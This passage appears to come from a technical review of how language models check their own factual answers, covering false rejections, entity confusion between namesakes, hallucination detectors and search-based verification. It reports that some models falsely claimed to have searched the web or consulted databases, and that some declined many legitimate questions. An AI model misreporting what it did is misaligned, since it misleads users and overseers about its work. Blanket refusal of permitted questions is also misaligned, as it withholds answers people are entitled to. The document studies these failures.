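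How often a model rejects its right answers also depends on the type of question. A model that slightly doubts its answer to a yes-or-no question has an obvious alternative, whereas a model that doubts "Canberra" in a trivia test has no other city to switch to unless it has a rival answer. Kumaran and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave Gemma nearly the same prompts for trivia and for a task with three labels, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gemma rejected 45% of its right answers on the "neither" items, compared with 2% on trivia. The model and the style of checking were the same, so the task must explain much of that gap, although the labels are also harder to judge than a trivia answer.

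Models sometimes overturn correct open answers too. On 100 HotpotQA questions, with the relevant documents supplied, GPT-4o overturned 17.9% of its correct answers. Some of these changes may have been only in form. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the question asks for the first name of a man's father. The model correctly answers "Lester", decides on review that a fuller answer would be better, and gives the father's full name. Although the model invented nothing, a scorer that accepts only "Lester" would count this as an overturned answer.

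Even recent models differ greatly in how they respond when asked to check an answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after they answered each of 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 right answers to 174, correcting seven wrong answers and abandoning two right ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 to 67, so it must have abandoned at least 66 right answers. Newer models can therefore still give way when questioned, and a builder cannot infer one model's behaviour from another's.

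Gemma's low corruption rate is encouraging, but few published studies test the leading models of 2026 on open-ended factual questions, so it is unconfirmed whether their rates are also low.

### What a rejection means

Gemma rejected only 2% of the right answers. A builder who sees a rejection needs to know how likely the rejected answer is to be wrong, which also depends on how many right answers there were to reject.

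Let *p* be the initial accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that the check rejects and *w* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The share of rejections that fall on right answers is then

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,w}$$

For Gemma, *r* is 0.02 and *w* is 0.32. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions, first at Gemma's own accuracy and then at 95%.

| Initial accuracy | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are false |
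|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 15 of 755 | 78 of 245 | 16% |
| 95% | 19 of 950 | 16 of 50 | 54% |

When 75.5% of the model's answers are correct, about one in six rejected answers is correct. At 95% accuracy, more than half are, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by much more, even though the check is no worse at judging any given answer. At about 94% accuracy, a rejected answer is as likely to be correct as wrong.

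The second row is a projection. A more accurate model might also give better verdicts, or its few remaining errors might be harder to spot. The result is also sensitive to small changes in *r*. The published 98% is rounded, and a true false-rejection rate of 1.5% or 2.5% would make the last entry 47% or 60%.

At 95% accuracy, a rejection is still informative because it raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 5% to 46%. That is a good reason to look for more evidence before discarding the answer, which is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

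When a model accepts its own answer, the builder gains only a little evidence that the answer is right. About 82% of the answers Gemma accepted were right, compared with 75.5% of all its answers.

### When a rejection demands a new answer

If the prompt that follows a rejection requires an answer, the model must choose again, even if it has no better candidate. A false rejection can therefore produce a hallucination, because the model may replace its preferred answer, which was correct, with a wrong one.

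Gemma changed 856 wrong answers, but only about a third became right, so more than 500 changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Not all of these were necessarily hallucinations, because some of the second answers were hedged. Checking did much less damage to right answers, but Gemma seldom rejected them. It is an open question how often false rejections would lead to invented answers in a model that rejects answers more readily.

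Asking a model to check an answer can also stop it from abstaining. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), the GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined some direct questions about past events, such as lottery results, and declined more often on subjects where they were less accurate. None of the models tested declined to verify an answer. A system that checks every answer may therefore get a firm verdict on a question the same model would have declined to answer.

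A model's description of its check is not good evidence that it checked anything. The Gemini models in that study often claimed to have consulted a database, though as far as the researchers knew, the models had no web search. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely claimed to have searched the web in about 40% of cases in one part of its evaluation.

A model's verdict can contradict the answer that follows it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Haiku rejected most small sums in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many. Haiku's rejection rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on how the question was phrased. These false rejections do no harm if the system shows the user only the revised answer, which repeats the correct sum, but they would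 do harm in a system that discards every rejected answer or has another model replace it.

### Checking more than once

Repeatedly asking a model to check its answer may not lead it to settle on the right one. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo "Are you sure?" for ten rounds, it changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. It was switching between "yes" and "no", the only two options, so its final answer depended on when the questioning stopped.

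*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight open models judged their own answers over repeated rounds on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Each model wrote out its reasoning in steps and then judged its final answer. If it rejected the answer, it looked for the first faulty step and restarted from the step before. In later rounds the models caught more of their wrong answers but recognised fewer of their right ones. Some of the decline in recognising right answers may be a selection effect, because the right answers still being checked are those the model has already rejected or produced after an earlier rejection.

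With one verdict per round, the process corrupted 10.9% of initially right answers and corrected 6.2% of initially wrong ones. At those rates, accuracy falls for any model that starts above about 36%. Samanta and colleagues also drew nine samples per round and tried different rules for combining them. Requiring all nine to indicate an error before revising cut corruption to 6.0%, but it also cut correction to 3.5%, so the break-even accuracy was still about 37%. Rejecting an answer whenever any sample indicated an error lowered the break-even accuracy to about 27%. Stricter rules for revising corrupted fewer right answers, but did not make the verdicts much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

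The corruption rate, the share of initially right answers that checking made wrong, depended on how the process ended. When the model accepted an answer, the rate was only 2.5%, and 6.4% of initially wrong answers were corrected. When it rejected an answer but could not find a faulty step, the corruption rate was 51.3%. When it ran out of rounds without accepting an answer, the rate was 77.4%. The researchers therefore made the system return to its first answer in those last two situations. With this rule, checking produced a net gain in nearly every round. They chose the rule after seeing where the damage occurred, and they did not test open-ended factual questions. Still, a question-answering system could easily adopt the rule by replacing the first answer only when the check accepts the new one.

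Planning problems show how badly repeated self-checking can fail when the model judges its answers poorly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solve four types of puzzle, judge its own solutions and try again for up to 15 rounds. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring requires connected points to have different colours. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problem with unrelated words. The researchers evaluated GPT-4's verdicts on larger sets of proposed solutions, and its accuracy on 100 problems of each type.

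| Task | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy, single attempt | Accuracy, GPT-4's own check | Accuracy, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 89.6% | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 93.5% | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 81.4% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 99.5% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, it rejected right solutions slightly more often than wrong ones, so its verdicts were not useful. The process discarded nearly every correct colouring and ended with a later, worse attempt. GPT-4's criticisms were no more useful, and often mentioned connections that did not exist in the graph. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected far more wrong solutions than right ones, and checking raised accuracy from 40% to 55%.

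In the last column, a program tests each solution exactly and tells GPT-4 only whether it is right. Stechly and colleagues also tried removing the feedback, giving GPT-4 the original problem up to 15 times, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the program accepted a solution. GPT-4 scored 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% on the four tasks, close to its results with feedback. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several guesses and a reliable verdict rather than from criticism.

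Newer models do much better on puzzles of this kind. On the logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used, four of the five models changed fewer than 1% of their right answers to wrong ones, and the fifth, Mistral Large, changed about 6%. In another test, which covered varied tasks, self-correction tended to help more on tasks that two AI judges had rated as easier to verify. Factual questions seldom include conditions that a model could check its answer against.

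## When the model confuses one person or thing with another

When checking a factual answer, a model sometimes attributes facts about one person, place or thing to another, an error called entity confusion. Shared or similar names cause some of these errors. Georgia is both a country and a US state, and the rare surname Adomite is one letter away from the mineral adamite. People with different names can also be hard to tell apart when their careers are alike, as with the physicists Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. In a related error, the model is given the name of something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up bookshop, and describes it anyway.

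### Shared and near-identical names

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested whether language models choose the right reading of an ambiguous name. The models averaged 85% accuracy, but this fell as low as 75% when the prompt gave too little detail. Even models that had the relevant knowledge applied it inconsistently and tended towards preferred readings.

Inside the model, mentions of different people or things that share a name become largely separate. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) recorded the internal states of five older models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, at mentions of names in running text. It measured how well mentions of the same entity clustered together and apart from the rest, on a scale where 1 means complete separation. For ambiguous names, the models scored between 0.8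 and 0.9. Llama 2 7B scored 0.38 at its input and 0.87 by layer 8. Mentions of the two Georgias start out mixed together and separate as the model combines the name with the words around it.

That separation depends on the model having the context. These models process a name before the words that follow it, so the researchers entered each sentence twice and recorded the second mention. The scores also measure clusters rather than answers, and a model could keep two namesakes apart internally and still give a wrong fact about one.

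When one entity had several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8. The researchers grouped the data differently for this test, so these scores cannot be compared directly with those for ambiguous names. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on names that differ as much as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, which refer to the same basketball team. If a check produces one name and the answer uses the other, the check might report a false conflict, though Sakata and colleagues did not test a checking step.

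For near-identical names, the best evidence comes from privacy research. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real personal names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. They put these names into short texts where either meaning would make sense and asked 12 models, including GPT-5, to find the personal information. Detection rates were 20–40% lower than for more recognisable names. For example, GPT models labelled the surname Adomite as a substance in a text about finding traces of Adomite at a work site. A model can therefore misread a rare name because it resembles a more familiar one, but the test did not measure how often this leads to a wrong answer to a question.

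The lawsuit *Battle v. Microsoft* concerns two men whose names differ only in the order of two letters. Jeffery Battle, who does business as the Aerospace Professor, sued in 2023 over an AI-written summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine. According to his complaint, the summary described his business and then said he had been sentenced to 18 years in prison. Jeffrey Leon Battle had received that sentence after pleading guilty to conspiring to levy war against the United States. A judge sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024, so the court did not rule on Microsoft's liability. Because Bing draws on web pages, the error may have come from combining pages about the two men rather than from what the model had memorised.

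### Names that refer to nothing

In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 about things that do not exist. They made some of the names, such as the species name "Penapis lusitanica", by recombining words from real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Nemo) invented the rest, including a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and the researchers searched the web to check that nothing with these names existed. In a separate test, the same models answered short questions about details in real Wikipedia articles.

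| Model | Treated a recombined name as real | Treated an invented business, event or product as real | Declined a question about a real subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than invented businesses, events and products. This may be because the parts of a recombined name are real and therefore familiar, or because species and medicines are more obscure than bookshops. The test does not separate these explanations. It also does not show whether a model made up its facts or used facts about a real species, which would be entity confusion.

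The last column shows the downside of caution. Llama 3.1 405B rarely described things that do not exist, but it also declined more than half of the questions about real subjects and answered only 31.6% of them correctly, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4o. A model that declined many questions could still fail to spot invented names. Claude 3 Sonnet declined questions about real subjects as often as Llama 3.1 405B did, but it accepted recombined names about five times as often. Google's Gemma 2 models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented, so their refusals in that category don't show whether they could tell the two apart.

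### Similar careers and one decisive fact

A model might confuse people with different names simply because it lacks knowledge about them. To test this, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built Scientist QA, which they describe in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They took Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and selected the pairs with the most similar profiles. For each pair, a Gemini model wrote a paragraph that broadly fit both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. Filtering left 2,925 questions.

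One question describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who delivered the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Witten and Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

The models answered each question twice, once with only the two names to choose from and once with both scientists' full profiles in the prompt. In separate conversations, they answered a yes-or-no question about each candidate, in this case whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. Web search was off throughout. In the table, a model "knew both facts" if it answered both yes-or-no questions correctly.

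| Model and reasoning setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Errors when the model knew both facts | Share of all names-only errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
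| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning was not far above chance. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all the errors, so the models could compare two scientists when the facts were in the prompt. They were less reliable at recalling the decisive fact and applying it. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because a Gemini model wrote the questions.

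In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model knew both facts. That share depends heavily on how much a model knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro knew both facts for about 97% of the questions, so most of its few errors had to be on those questions. A better measure is the error rate among questions where the model knew both facts. This rate was 34.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning and 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the low setting. With more reasoning, the rates fell to 6.0% and 2.6%. Lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions also count as knowledge, so some of these errors probably did involve a missing fact. But the models got both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors.

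When a model lacked only one of the two facts, its error rate depended on which one. GPT-5.2 on the high setting had an error rate of 46.0% without the fact that rules out the wrong scientist, and 31.8% without the fact that fits the right one. The difference ran the same way in all eight settings. The fact that Einstein won the prize therefore seems to protect better against answering "Einstein" than the fact that Witten never won it.

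Other subjects produce similar errors. GPT-5.2 answered 500 questions about pairs in each of three categories, and chose wrongly 7.2% of the time for athletes, 9.6% for musicians and 17.4% for buildings. On Scientist QA, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better for some models than for others. Gemini 3.1 Pro on the low setting reported an average confidence of 97 out of 100 when right and 76 when wrong, while DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning averaged 85 in both cases.

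Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a model's final answer with facts it gives separately, but they did not test this as a checking step. Suppose a system changes an answer only when the model's two separate facts both point to the other scientist. Based on their published counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the low setting, this rule would fix 424 of 699 wrong answers and break 16 of 2,226 right ones, raising accuracy from 76.1% to 90.1%.

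A stricter rule, which rejects every answer that the two facts do not jointly support, would reject 417 (18.7%) of the right answers. In 401 of these cases the model got one fact right and one wrong, for example by crediting both scientists with the prize, or neither. Conflicting facts are therefore a poor reason to reject an answer. Both projections also give the check an advantage, because the researchers had already identified the rival candidate and the decisive fact, which a real system would have to find.

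### Competing associations

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to competition between associations learned in training. In their example, the model is asked about a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. Training text links special relativity to Einstein so often that the link can outweigh the word "not", and the model answers "Einstein".

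Their model treats an answer as the result of an association, which pairs a cue in the question with a relation that the cue calls up. Let *f* be how common an association is in the training text, and *s* the probability that it leads to its own answer once it is active. One association leads to the right answer and the other to a tempting wrong one. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{\text{probability of the wrong answer}}{\text{probability of the right answer}} \gtrsim \frac{f_{\text{wrong}}}{f_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}}}$$

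The first fraction on the right compares how common the two associations are. The second compares how strongly each one leads to its own answer once it is active. If the misleading association is more common and leads to its answer at least as strongly, the wrong answer is more probable than the correct one.

The result assumes that only the two candidates and their associations matter, and that neither association leads to the other's answer. Its strongest assumption is that, once the question has brought up the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. This in effect rules out any influence from the decisive fact, so the theorem comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues say this assumption suits candidates that seldom appear together in training text. If the two often appear together, the model may have learned what distinguishes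 them.

They also give a version in which the question has some influence. If the wording can multiply or divide the weight of any association by at most a factor *B*, the misleading association still outweighs the correct one when it is more than *B*² times as common, because the wording can at most raise the correct one's weight by *B* and lower the misleading one's by *B*. If *B* is 3, a misleading association 20 times as common would still outweigh the correct one by at least 20 to 9.

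Models do not drift towards the more famous scientist. This is an obvious test of the account, because famous names appear more often in training text. Hu and colleagues scored fame by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 on the high setting had an error rate of 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the others. Questions that included a very famous scientist were also easier than the rest.

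The researchers conclude that the competition is between specific links, such as a person and a prize or a person and a university, rather than between names. The models missed the same ten questions in all eight settings, most of them about education or awards. One question offered Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold, who both won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. These shared failures fit the explanation, but the questions could also simply be hard. Nobody outside the developers can count the links in these models' training data, and Hu and colleagues did not observe the competition inside the models. The finding that models fail to use facts they can state is much better supported than this explanation of it.

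### How easily detectors find these errors

Hu and colleagues also tested whether existing hallucination detectors could identify wrong answers to Scientist QA, this time using answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

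| Detector | What it works from | All questions | Questions where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | differences in meaning between repeated answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | consistency between repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Three internal-state detectors | the model's internal states | 0.569–0.657 | 0.573–0.730 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | the scientists' true profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
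| MiniCheck, comparing both candidates | the scientists' true profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance at detecting the wrong answers because the model was often confident in them. The method measures disagreement among sampled answers, and there is none when the model keeps choosing Einstein.

MiniCheck had information that semantic entropy lacked, so the gap between 0.528 and 0.987 does not mean that MiniCheck is the better detector in general. It received the complete, correct profiles after the model had answered, and the decisive facts came from those same profiles. The test also supplied the rival candidate. A system in use would first have to find accurate documents about the right people, and a search can return documents about a namesake instead.

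The two MiniCheck results can be compared more fairly because both versions had the profiles. Comparing the candidates with each other raised the score from 0.809 to 0.987. Similar scientists have most biographical details in common, so a profile can appear to support the wrong person on nearly every point. Comparing the candidates shows the one point where they differ.

### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

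If a model has no facts about the person in a question, it should abstain. Whether it does depends partly on an internal signal that responds to the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate signals, few of them active at once. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could state facts about them. Some signals were active almost only when it could and others almost only when it could not, and the same signals worked across all four types.

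The signals respond to small changes in a name. "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity signal in Gemma 2 2B, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity signal. Likewise, the film title *12 Angry Men* activates the known-entity signal, and the invented title *20 Angry Men* activates the unknown-entity signal. So one wrong letter can make a name unfamiliar to a model instead of leading the model to mistake it for a similar famous name.

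The researchers tested whether the signals influence answers by changing the signals' strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity signal made the model decline nearly every question, and also one about a well-known player. Removing that signal made refusals much rarer. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the unaltered model declined to answer, but strengthening the known-entity signal made it invent an answer. Overall, strengthening the known-entity signal reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

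The unknown-entity signal seems to work partly by interrupting recall. In Gemma 2, certain components copy facts from the model's internal state at the name to where the answer begins. Strengthening the signal made these components give less weight to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person.

Asking a model directly whether it knows someone is less informative. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favored "yes" even for entities it did not know. Used as a check, this question would probably miss many unknown names.

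Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A group of internal features pushes the model to reply that it lacks the information, and a known-entity feature suppresses them when the name is familiar. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

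The suppression can also happen by mistake. Anthropic found cases where Claude recognised a name but had no other information about the person. The known-entity feature switched off the default refusal, and the model invented an answer.

Questions about an obscure person who shares a famous person's name seem especially likely to trigger this mistake, because the name is familiar. This is an inference from the two research teams' results, since neither reports testing such pairs. It also goes beyond the cases they studied, because the model would have real facts to draw on, but about the wrong person.

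### How a namesake could cause a false rejection

The same confusion can arise when a system checks its answers by writing a narrower question and answering it separately, as Chain-of-Verification does. For example, two well-known people are named Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher and the basketball player, and the model could answer the narrower question about the wrong one.

1. A user asks where the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan earned his doctorate. The model answers "the University of California, San Diego", which is right.
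2. The checking step writes the question "Which university did Michael Jordan attend?" and leaves out his profession.
3. The name is familiar, so the model does not abstain. It recalls the basketball player and answers "the University of North Carolina".
4. The checking step compares the two universities, finds a mismatch and gives the verdict "wrong". This is a false rejection.
5. The revision stage writes "the University of North Carolina", so the user receives a hallucination in place of a correct answer.

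The case is invented, and the full sequence is inferred rather than measured, though separate studies support parts of it. Sedova and colleagues measured how often models choose the wrong reading of a name, and found more errors when the prompt gave less detail. The work on Gemma and Claude shows that familiarity with a name can keep a model from abstaining. Scientist QA shows that a model can state the relevant facts and still pick the wrong person, but it has no checking step. None of these studies measured what share of false rejections comes from namesakes, and that share could be small compared with other causes, such as a prompt that implies doubt.

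The same error can also make a check accept a wrong answer. If the first answer had been "the University of North Carolina", the checking question would have produced the same answer and the check would have accepted it. A model that confuses two people when it answers may well confuse them again when it checks, in which case the agreement between the two answers is little evidence that they are correct.

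A builder could measure the effect by comparing questions about people who have a more famous namesake with questions about equally obscure people who do not, using only answers that were right before the check. A higher false-rejection rate in the first group would suggest that the shared name is responsible. Repeating the test with the person's profession or dates in every checking question would show how much of the difference comes from leaving those details out. Including them takes almost no effort, and the lower accuracy that Sedova and colleagues found with underspecified prompts is reason enough to do so before anyone has run the test.

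## Checking an answer against outside sources

A model that reviews its own answer usually has no new information. A search can supply some, and the potential gain is large, since models made almost no errors on Scientist QA when given the scientists' true profiles. A deployed system has to find such documents itself, make sure they concern the right person or thing, and compare them correctly with the answer, and a mistake at any of these steps can lead it to reject a correct answer.

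### The procedure and its origins

A full check has six steps.

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact. "The physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer was born in Kattowitz and won a Nobel Prize in 1963" contains two.
2. Write a search query for each claim. The query should include whatever identifies the subject, such as "physicist", and leave out the fact under test, so that the search does not favour pages that repeat it.
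3. Retrieve pages and read the relevant passages in full.
4. Confirm that each page concerns the right entity by comparing details such as profession, dates and place.
5. Compare the claim with the passages that remain.
6. Return "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".

An answer that is a single name does not need to be split. Only "contradicted" is a verdict that the answer is wrong, while "not found" leaves open whether it is correct.

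*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) traces claim-by-claim checking to FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which compares each fact in a text with Wikipedia and labels it supported or not supported. SAFE (2024) searches Google instead. VeriScore (2024) skips unverifiable statements, such as opinions, and adds a third label. Researchers built these tools to score models. When a system uses the same method to check a live answer, a labeling error that would slightly shift a model's score can keep a correct answer from the user.

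SAFE reads only the short excerpts that a search engine returns, so it can mark a true claim as unsupported when the decisive passage is in a table or footnote further down the page (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026, *HalluHard*). The checker in *HalluHard* opens web pages and PDF files and keeps searching, for up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence. Fan, Delsad and colleagues tested both checkers on more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Their checker agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

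### What search achieves and leaves undone

Models with web search make few errors on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, a test in which about 3% of the questions are faulty.

Their own benchmark, HalluHard, is much harder. It contains 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model adds two follow-up questions to each. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the hallucination rate is the share of responses with at least one invented package, import or function call.

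| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose in two cases, but the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

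Search was much better at preventing invented references than at preventing unsupported details. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For example, one claim in the benchmark correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Unsupported details remained common partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

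These figures come from models that searched while writing, so they don't measure the correction or corruption rate of a check applied afterwards. They also include true statements with wrong citations as hallucinations. Newer models have replaced both models in the table.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), which comes closer to testing a checking step, collected 33 cases in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, made a claim without evidence although one tool call would have settled the matter. The model corrected all 33 claims when given evidence against them and kept all 33 when given evidence for them. In a separate test, an automatic rule that fetched missing evidence corrected ten wrong claims and kept all 11 right ones. These samples are small. Even if checking made the model drop 9% of supported claims, it would still keep all 33 about one time in 20. Both tests also took place under good conditions,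 because the evidence was easy to find and settled the question.

### Pages about a namesake

A correct answer about one person can look wrong when checked against a page about another. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tested three ways of answering questions from company filings, including some about people who shared a surname. In 180 attempts, the systems produced six confident falsehoods, all from treating different people with the same surname as one person. The researchers chose those surnames deliberately, so the count does not measure how common the error is elsewhere.

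Retrieved pages often give no sign of a mistake. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports that models are generally better at noticing a factual error in a question than an ambiguous name. A factual error tends to conflict with the pages they find, but when a name is ambiguous, the pages about one namesake can all agree, and the model follows them. *InteractComp* (2025) tested models on 210 questions, each written to fit both the correct answer and a similar wrong one until the model asked for more details. The best of 17 models answered 13.73% correctly, compared with 71.50% when it had all the details from the start.

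A search query needs the same identifying details as a checking question. Saeed and Razniewski had models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then searched for evidence using only the subject's name. This kept the article from influencing the evidence they judged it against, but a name alone does not distinguish between two people who share it.

A system can also check for ambiguity before it searches for evidence. *mimeo* (2026) describes software that gathers a public figure's work from the web. The software first uses one search and one model call to decide whether the name could refer to several notable people, such as an economist and a basketball coach. If so, it asks the user to choose, or stops if no user is available.

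Builders who control the documents can store them by entity. *MES-RAG* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this for information about cars, so that a question about one model would not retrieve text about a similar one. Accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.83 with a basic retrieval system, and by 0.12 to 0.14 with four more advanced ones. The system also rewrites the question, so separate storage may not account for the whole gain. If the entity is missing from the collection, the system returns a notice saying so instead of an answer based on the nearest match.

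An identity check must also recognise when two names refer to the same thing. A claim about Bangkok does not conflict with a page about Krung Thep Maha Nakhon, which is the city's Thai name. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) includes this example in its instructions to the checking model. People's names can also change. In an example from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an agent looking for a woman's birth name found both Prevett and Robertson. A request for the history of her names showed that Prevett was her birth name and Robertson came from her second husband. Looking for more pages with either name would not have explained the conflict.

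### When "not found" becomes "false"

Some systems tell the model to treat a lack of evidence as a contradiction. The prompt in *ClaimCheck* (2025) tells the model to label a claim "Refuted" if no credible source supports it. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), the "REFUTE" verdict also applies when a thorough search finds no supporting evidence.

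There is a reasonable argument for rejecting an answer when a search finds no support for it, if the search would almost certainly have found support for a correct answer. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right before the search, and the search never finds support for a wrong answer. If it finds support for 95% of right answers about famous people, an empty search lowers the chance to 17%. If it finds support for only 30% of right answers about obscure people, an empty search lowers the chance to just 74%. Rejecting the answer makes sense in the first case but would usually be a mistake in the second.

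Searches fail to settle a claim far more often than they contradict it. Saeed and Razniewski checked articles that GPT-5 mini had written from memory about subjects covered by Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of an article's claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. A check that counted every unsupported claim as wrong would have rejected nearly 32% of the claims, although Wikipedia contradicted only about one in 26 of those. Some of the unsettled claims were surely false, but the search could not show which.

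Even a verdict of "contradicted" may be wrong. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the checker's verdicts on these claims, 33 of each kind, and judged that the evidence contradicted only 24 claims in total. By the annotator's judgment, then, at least nine of the checker's 33 "contradicted" verdicts were mistaken.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured the false rejections more directly. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had accepted or rejected, without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, they considered 97% of the accepted claims supported, but also 35% of the rejected ones.

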